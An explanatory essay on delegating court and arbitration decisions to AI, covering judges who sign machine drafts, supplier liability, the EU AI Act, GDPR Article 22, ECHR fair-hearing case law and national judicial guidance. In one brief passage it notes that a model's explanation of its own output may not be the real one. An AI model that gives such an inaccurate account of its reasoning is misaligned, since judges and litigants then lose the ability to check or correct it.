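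A software supplier can't rely on the same justification, because it has no judicial independence to protect. Other parts of the legal system already make someone answerable for software. When the English solicitors' regulator approved Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm, it held named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and required the firm to carry insurance, according to a statement quoted by the Supreme Court of India. Unlike that firm's clients, a tenant who loses a case because of a mistake by a court's software usually has no one to claim from.

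Compensation need not cost much in small cases. In the earlier comparison of 10,000 deposit disputes, sign-off left 590 wrong rulings and saved judges about 3,333 hours. If the average mistake cost somebody £200, compensating for all of them would cost £118,000, or about £35 per hour saved. The actual bill would be lower, because many mistakes would never be discovered.

If the supplier pays for wrong rulings, the contract should not limit payment to those a judge overturns on appeal, because the supplier would then have a financial incentive to favour the side that appeals more often. In the earlier example, landlords appealed 35% of the wrong rulings against them and tenants 5%, so a mistake against a landlord would cost the supplier about seven times as much on average. Basing the payments on a random audit of all rulings would remove that incentive.

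### When the arbitrator did not decide

Parties to an arbitration choose and pay a particular person to decide their dispute, so they can ask a court to set the award aside if that person left the decision to someone else. Suppose the contractor in the wiring dispute has to pay $40,000 and suspects that the arbitrator signed a machine's draft without reading the file. The contractor has to show that something was wrong with the process, not just that the award is wrong. South African courts, for example, can set aside an award for misconduct or a gross irregularity.

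*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a South African case about an arbitrator's use of a human assistant. In 1999 Milo, then a trainee lawyer, wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds. Reynolds had first explained his views and how he wanted the award written, and he later restructured and edited the draft. The losing company discovered Milo's role from Reynolds's itemised bill and argued that he had delegated the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The court said the ultimate question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

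The same test would work for software, but the losing party would have more trouble finding evidence, since a machine can draft a decision in minutes and its work may never appear on a bill. In the Canadian case mentioned earlier, which Milo attributes to the Quebec Superior Court, invented authorities revealed that the arbitrator had used software.

Parties who choose the American Arbitration Association's tool consent to a machine's draft and a human arbitrator's review. Their consent doesn't cover an award made without that review. As with judges, recording a provisional view before opening the draft would help arbitrators defend their awards. It would also protect the winning party, who could otherwise lose the award because of something only the arbitrator knew.

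Meliniotis thinks that if software decides a dispute without a human arbitrator, an English court should refuse to treat the decision as an award, because the law regards an arbitrator's authority as personal. The court might appoint a human arbitrator instead. No reported case has tested this. The parties could still read the software's decision and settle on the same terms, since they would then have made the decision themselves.

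### Does a signature make the judge responsible?

Under sign-off, courts can point to the judge who signed. Meliniotis distinguishes liability from responsibility to explain why this matters even though judges rarely pay damages. By signing, a judge agrees to answer for the reasoning and the result. The judge also has a reason to read the draft first, since a ruling that cites an invented case would at least embarrass whoever signed it.

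But judges can also be blamed, because they signed a ruling, for things they did not control. Suppose a court gives a judge ten minutes for each of 1,000 draft rulings on deposits. A hundred drafts are wrong and the judge corrects half of them, so 50 wrong rulings go out under the judge's name. The judge would probably catch more by spending half an hour on each draft, but would fall far behind. The court set the pace, so it shares responsibility for those 50 rulings.

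Blame also depends on the type of mistake. A judge who signs an invented citation deserves criticism, but one who had no time to open the file is less to blame for overlooking a photograph in it. If the model undervalues photographs in every case, the court or the supplier should have found that through testing.

A judge who signs a ruling drafted by software can reasonably be expected to explain it and correct its mistakes. Disciplining the judge is fair only if the judge had the evidence, enough time and real freedom to reject the draft. The judge's signature doesn't compensate anyone harmed by a wrong ruling. The court could make its own share of the responsibility visible by naming the official who sets the number of drafts per judge and the one who approved the software. Otherwise, judges can blame the workload, managers can point to the judges' signatures, and the supplier can say that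 a human made the final decision.

### Clerks' drafts and the "threat from within"

Meliniotis thinks the danger begins well before a judge signs a decision without reading it. Suppose an adjudicator in a construction dispute has hundreds of pages to read and little time, and starts from a software summary that already singles out certain delays and notices as important. If the summaries keep looking sensible, the adjudicator has less and less reason to work through a dispute independently, and gradually becomes the decision's editor or publisher rather than its author. Meliniotis argues that the profession will then struggle to explain why it needs a human to sign at all.

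Meliniotis would therefore allow software to check for arithmetic and typing errors and, at most, to help express conclusions that the decision-maker has already reached. It should not summarise the parties' cases, identify the issues, weigh the evidence or produce the substance of the reasons. This is much stricter than the current practice Opperman found in the UK, Canada, Australia and the United States, where courts generally accept summaries, research and drafting help as long as the judge verifies the output.

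Judges have long signed drafts by their clerks. Reynolds's award would meet even Meliniotis's standard, because he had formed his views before Milo started writing. But clerks also summarise files and identify issues before a judge has decided anything. If a judge who relies on that help still counts as the decision's author, the same may be true when a machine writes the summary.

A clerk still differs from a model in important ways. A judge can ask a clerk why a photograph is missing from the summary, and the clerk can remember, apologise or lose the job. A model's explanation may not be the real one. Clerks also work slowly, which limits how many drafts a judge receives, while a machine could produce a thousand deposit drafts in a morning. Comparing the model to a clerk is therefore a good defence of a judge who knows the file, gives directions and edits the result, but a poor defence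 of one who approves drafts as fast as they arrive, which would be no more excusable if a clerk had written them.

Meliniotis's prediction that assistance will weaken the case for human judges is less convincing. A court can use software for summaries and still insist on a human decision because the parties need someone who can answer for it. Meliniotis makes that argument too, and says it would hold even if machines became more accurate than people. The gradual loss of independent judgment is a more serious concern, and courts can look for it. If judges spend less time on each file every year and their provisional views increasingly match the software's drafts, they may be starting to approve the drafts without judging the cases themselves.

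### What people consider fair

For *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of a legal decision and told them different things about who had made it. Participants rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair, both in the procedure and in how it treated people. They rated joint decisions by a human and an AI about the same as purely human ones.

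This suggests that people care about having a human involved, but the study is too small to show that they see no difference between human and hybrid decisions. If the researchers divided the participants equally, each group had 88 people, and the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. People who have just lost a real case may also react differently.

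Participants responded to what the researchers told them about the decision-maker, not to the quality of anyone's review. A court could therefore be tempted to make its rulings seem fairer by adding the signature of a judge who had barely read them. If litigants later learned how little the judge had done, they might trust the court less than if it had admitted that a machine made the decision.

Outsiders usually can't check how well the software works either. Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University reviewed the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that only seven of the 45 tools Sargeant focused on had any public evaluation data. Many tools came with claims about faster processing or satisfied users, but no published method behind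 them. Sargeant also found that evaluations had not measured fairness, or whether people understood what was happening to them.

Of the 38 tools, 12 assist courts and tribunals with work such as transcription, scheduling and form processing. Some owners may have run tests that they did not publish, but unpublished tests don't help a litigant who wants to challenge the software. A chatbot may not help her much either. Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool based on GPT-4, and 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. A tenant who asks only "can I challenge a court decision?" will get a general answer. To argue that the court's software overlooks photographs, she would need to know how often it does so, and the court or the supplier would have to publish that figure.

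## Which of these arrangements does the law allow?

No country appears to have a single law that sets out which parts of a case a court may give to a machine. Courts in the European Union must follow the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits decisions made by software alone. They must also respect the right to a fair hearing in the European Convention on Human Rights. Elsewhere, many of the limits come from guidance that courts write for their own judges.

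### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must document them, test their accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee them. The court must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. It doesn't set a minimum share of the system's errors that they must catch.

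Some tools escape the category because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improve work that a person has already finished. The European Commission's help site for the Act gives examples for courts in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, and they fit the four allocations fairly well:

| Allocation | What the AI does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
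| Triage | Assigns cases to judges by specialism and workload | Outside the category |
| Triage | Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Triage | Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
| Sign-off | Drafts a judgment or its reasons | High-risk |
| Sign-off or machine-first | Generates small-claims decisions or payment orders | High-risk |
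| Second opinion | Lists facts in the file that a finished draft doesn't address | Exempt |
| Second opinion | Suggests how the judge should answer a factual question | Not exempt |

Software that chooses between a hearing and a decision on paper is harder to classify. The AI Act Service Desk warns that assignment software may be treated differently if it also assesses whether a case should be heard in public. Having software send the tenant's claim for a decision on paper looks similar, and it could harm her if the case depends on whether she is telling the truth.

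A court can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If one module extracts the facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests text for the ruling, the Service Desk assesses them together. A judge's signature doesn't change the system's category either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act requires human involvement in a high-risk system, and that involvement is not a reason to classify the system as low-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

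The Act also exempts some tools that detect departures from earlier decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. A tool that audits old rulings could qualify, but a system like China's Faxin probably couldn't, because its warnings are meant to change rulings that judges haven't yet issued.

### Does the Act ban machine-first rulings?

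According to Recital 61 of the Act, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, concludes that the Act in effect prohibits AI as the sole decision-maker in court. The Court of Justice may eventually read it that way, but the legal basis is weak. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and can't create a prohibition by itself, and the Act's list of banned practices doesn't include deciding court cases by machine. EU legislators can write an explicit ban on fully automated decisions when they want one, as they did in the Digital Services Act for complaints about platforms' decisions.

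None of the high-risk duties apply to courts yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of these standards had come out by October 2026, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Tools already in use by December 2027 have longer to comply. If a court installs a drafting tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the tool need not comply until 2 August 2030. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, so the court would have a reason to keep an outdated model for almost three years.

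The Act also fits poorly with the way many judges now use AI. It classifies a system by the purpose its supplier intended, and the supplier of a general chatbot may never have intended it for court rulings. A court that adapts such a chatbot to draft judgments can take on the supplier's duties. It is less clear what happens when one judge pastes a file into a public chatbot without telling anyone.

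### When a draft counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

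A machine's order on the tenant's deposit would clearly be such a decision, so a court would need either her explicit consent or legislation allowing it. A right to a human appeal would be an obvious safeguard to include in that legislation. As Deputat notes, the right not to be subject to such decisions belongs only to natural persons, so a landlord that is a company couldn't use it. Data protection authorities have no power to supervise courts' judicial work, so the tenant would probably have to raise the point in an appeal.

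The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that an automated step can itself be the decision, so sign-off may be less safe than it seems, even though a judge makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA declined to give details and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

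If a judge signs nearly every deposit draft unchanged, then by the same reasoning the draft that awards £150 for the worktop could be the decision, and the signature a formality. Deputat writes that Article 22 doesn't extend to AI that merely assists a judge, but after SCHUFA this depends on how much the judge relies on the AI. The comparison isn't exact, since SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while a court controls both the draft and the ruling. European data protection regulators reach much the same result on different grounds. Their guidelines require meaningful rather than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

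The Court set no threshold for strong reliance. The share of drafts that judges sign unchanged would be a poor basis for one, because it is weak evidence of how carefully judges read the drafts. A court that wants to stay outside Article 22 should already be recording judges' provisional views and testing whether judges catch mistakes planted in the drafts.

National rules differ as well. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 and allows most automated decisions as long as people can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the question about signatures remains. France has had a stricter rule since 1978, which bars courts from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate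 aspects of their personality. That would seem to rule out the risk scores that US bail judges use, even when a judge makes the final decision.

### Can a human hearing cure a machine's first ruling?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The European Court of Human Rights said in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, with the necessary technical competence and moral integrity. The Court was writing about people and does not appear to have ruled on whether a machine could be a tribunal, but it is hard to see how software could have moral integrity. A machine-first system probably has to rely on the appeal to a human judge to satisfy Article 6.

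The Court accepts this for some bodies. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about disciplining doctors, it held that a professional body need not meet every requirement of Article 6 if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review its decisions. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), it let officials impose fines for minor traffic offences, provided the driver could take the case to a proper court.

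Whether a right of appeal is enough depends heavily on what the appeal judge can review. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), a woman had applied late for housing benefit, and a review board that included councillors from the authority paying the benefit didn't believe her explanation for the delay. The High Court could check whether the board had acted lawfully but couldn't decide for itself whether she was telling the truth, and the European Court found a violation. If a machine found that a tenant had scorched the worktop, and the appeal judge could ask only whether that finding was clearly wrong, the tenant would have a similar complaint. Allowing the judge to decide the question afresh would answer that complaint.

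Even fresh review may not be enough if the machine sits as an ordinary court. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a trial judge had earlier investigated the same defendant, and the government argued that the appeal had made up for the judge's earlier role. The Court disagreed, because the exception for professional and administrative bodies doesn't excuse a state from providing an impartial court at first instance. A government could try to avoid the problem by calling the machine's ruling an administrative proposal that lapses when anyone objects, much like a German payment order. This would change more than the label if a single click were enough to bring the case before a judge.

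Two US Supreme Court decisions show why the answer may depend on what is wrong with the machine. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), a mayor who was responsible for the village's finances also fined motorists. The Court held that a later trial before a neutral judge didn't cure this, because the driver was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. Four years later, in *North v. Russell*, it allowed a judge with no legal training to try a drunk driver, because the driver could demand a completely new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. If these cases are a guide, a fresh hearing can make up for a first decision-maker who lacks skill but not for one with a stake in the result. A machine that sometimes misreads invoices resembles the untrained judge, while one supplied by a company that also works for large landlords would be more like the mayor.

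People who don't use a right of appeal have not necessarily given up their right to a hearing. Under the Convention, a person can waive a hearing, but the waiver must be unequivocal. A tenant who reads the order and accepts it has arguably waived a hearing, but one who never opened the letter has not.

### Where courts tell their judges to stop

Guidance for judges goes into more detail about the steps of a case, and court systems disagree about how far AI use should go. In England and Wales, the October 2026 position statement bars AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled.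 Pilots have used AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains that separate guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

The word "displacing" is open to interpretation. A judge who adopts a machine's reasons without thinking has let them displace their own, but one who rewrites half of them may not have. The statement clearly rules out machine-first decisions for now. However, it is a policy that guides the senior judiciary and the officials they work with, so Parliament can still authorise such decisions by statute. The 2022 Act on automatic online convictions already does so for some minor offences.

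Quebec's rules are much clearer. In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had cited fake cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes the ten pages of joint guidelines that the province's courts issued in response. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find information in sources they specify, and for administrative work. They may not use it for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing credibility, choosing the outcome or drafting the reasons. These rules bar sign-off entirely and most second opinions, since telling a judge that an award looks too high involves analysing the facts.

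According to Williams, a New York advisory committee has said that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This would permit sign-off if the judge actually makes the decision. But the state's interim policy, which binds judges and court staff, calls general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, whether they run on a public or a private model. Approval certifies only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a given task. So judges may in principle delegate drafting, but they may have few tools they can use for it.

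India's high courts supervise the lower courts in their states and can set rules for them. The High Court of Kerala's 2025 policy for its district courts forbids using AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments. It allows approved tools for tasks such as scheduling, and requires courts to record each use. A losing party could find that record more useful than the prohibition. Quebec's guidelines don't require judges to disclose that they used AI, and Lee points out that a false citation may be the only sign that a judge used it.

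Suppose the deposit judge reads the file, decides that the tenant owes £110 for the worktop, and asks software to draft the reasons. New York's committee would allow this if a suitable tool existed. Quebec's rule would forbid it, even though the judge decided first. In England and Wales, the answer depends on whether drafting the reasons displaces the judge's reasoning. Quebec's rule is the easiest to follow and keeps judges writing their own reasons, but it rules out the safer way of drafting along with the riskier one.

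Breaking the guidance doesn't automatically make a ruling invalid. The losing party still needs a ground of appeal, and courts have so far disagreed about rulings that judges wrote with AI. Lee expects that such a ruling in Canada would probably fail the test in *Cojocaru*, a 2013 medical negligence case in which the trial judge had copied most of the reasons from the plaintiffs' written arguments. A ruling fails that test if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge didn't independently decide the issues.

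That prediction seems too strong. In *Cojocaru*, Canada's Supreme Court refused to set a judgment aside for copying, even though only 47 of its 368 paragraphs were mainly in the judge's own words. Courts presume that a judge has done the job, and they would start with the same presumption about a judge who signs a machine's draft. The losing party's best reply is that the hospital in *Cojocaru* could answer the arguments the judge copied, whereas the parties may never see a machine's draft.

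### Why arbitration allows more

Two companies with a $40,000 dispute over wiring can agree to rules that a court couldn't impose on them. They can choose the arbitrator and the procedure, and give up the right to a public hearing in court. The European Court of Human Rights accepts such a waiver if it is free, lawful and unequivocal. Sign-off is therefore easy to justify in arbitration when both sides opt in, as they do with the American Arbitration Association's tool.

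An award made by a machine alone is much less secure. French law on domestic arbitration and Dutch arbitration law require an arbitrator to be a natural person. France also forbids online arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data. Meliniotis thinks an English court should not recognise such an award. Even if one country accepted it, the winner might have to collect the money in another. Under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, courts there can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy.

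The parties can't waive the AI Act's duties either. Recital 61 extends the high-risk category to tools that dispute resolution bodies use for the same purposes, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

Consent also has to be real. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had to accept a sports arbitration clause or stop competing professionally. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court held that she hadn't freely given up her rights, so the arbitration had to meet the standards of Article 6. A tenant who must sign a standard agreement to get a flat is in a similar position. Under English law, an arbitration clause in her tenancy agreement doesn't bind her for claims of up to £5,000 if her landlord lets property as a business. The two construction companies would find Vos's condition of fully informed consent much easier to meet.

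### Is there a right to a human decision?

The rules so far are based on the assumption that people should be able to have a human judge. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considers several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none supports it.

Accuracy can't justify a right to a human decision, because machines are sometimes more accurate than people. If a machine got 5% of deposit cases wrong and judges got 10% wrong, a tenant who insisted on a judge would double her risk of a mistaken ruling. People's wish to take part in the decision and hear reasons isn't enough either, because many human decisions offer little of either, and a person's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Machines treat people as members of a category, but officials generalise too, often from worse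 data. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The state would have to show that its system was properly designed and tested, including for discrimination.

This is a strong argument against relying on a signature. A tenant gains little from a human who approves a thousand drafts in a few days, but might gain a lot from being able to demand the machine's error rate for cases like hers. Huq was writing mainly about predictive tools, such as those for bail and welfare, where a mistake is easier to define. It is harder to calibrate a machine that decides how much a scorched worktop is worth, because no later event will show that £150 was wrong.

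The best reply comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), in which Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be liable to be judged. A judge who rules against a tenant lives under the same law and could one day lose a home or a case, but a machine can't. Unlike most objections to machine judges, this argument would still hold if machines became better than human judges at every measurable part of the work.

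The argument's weakness is that the reversal is often theoretical, since few judges are likely to face eviction or wait for housing benefit. It also leaves open how much of a case the human must decide. A judge who rubber-stamps drafts hardly satisfies it, because nobody who could be in the tenant's place has thought about her case. A fresh appeal might satisfy it, if she can easily obtain one. The argument is much stronger where the state can imprison someone or take away a child than in a dispute over £150, where a tenant facing a two-year wait might sensibly prefer the machine. That would support a right to a human decision that people can give up in small money cases, provided they know what they are giving up.
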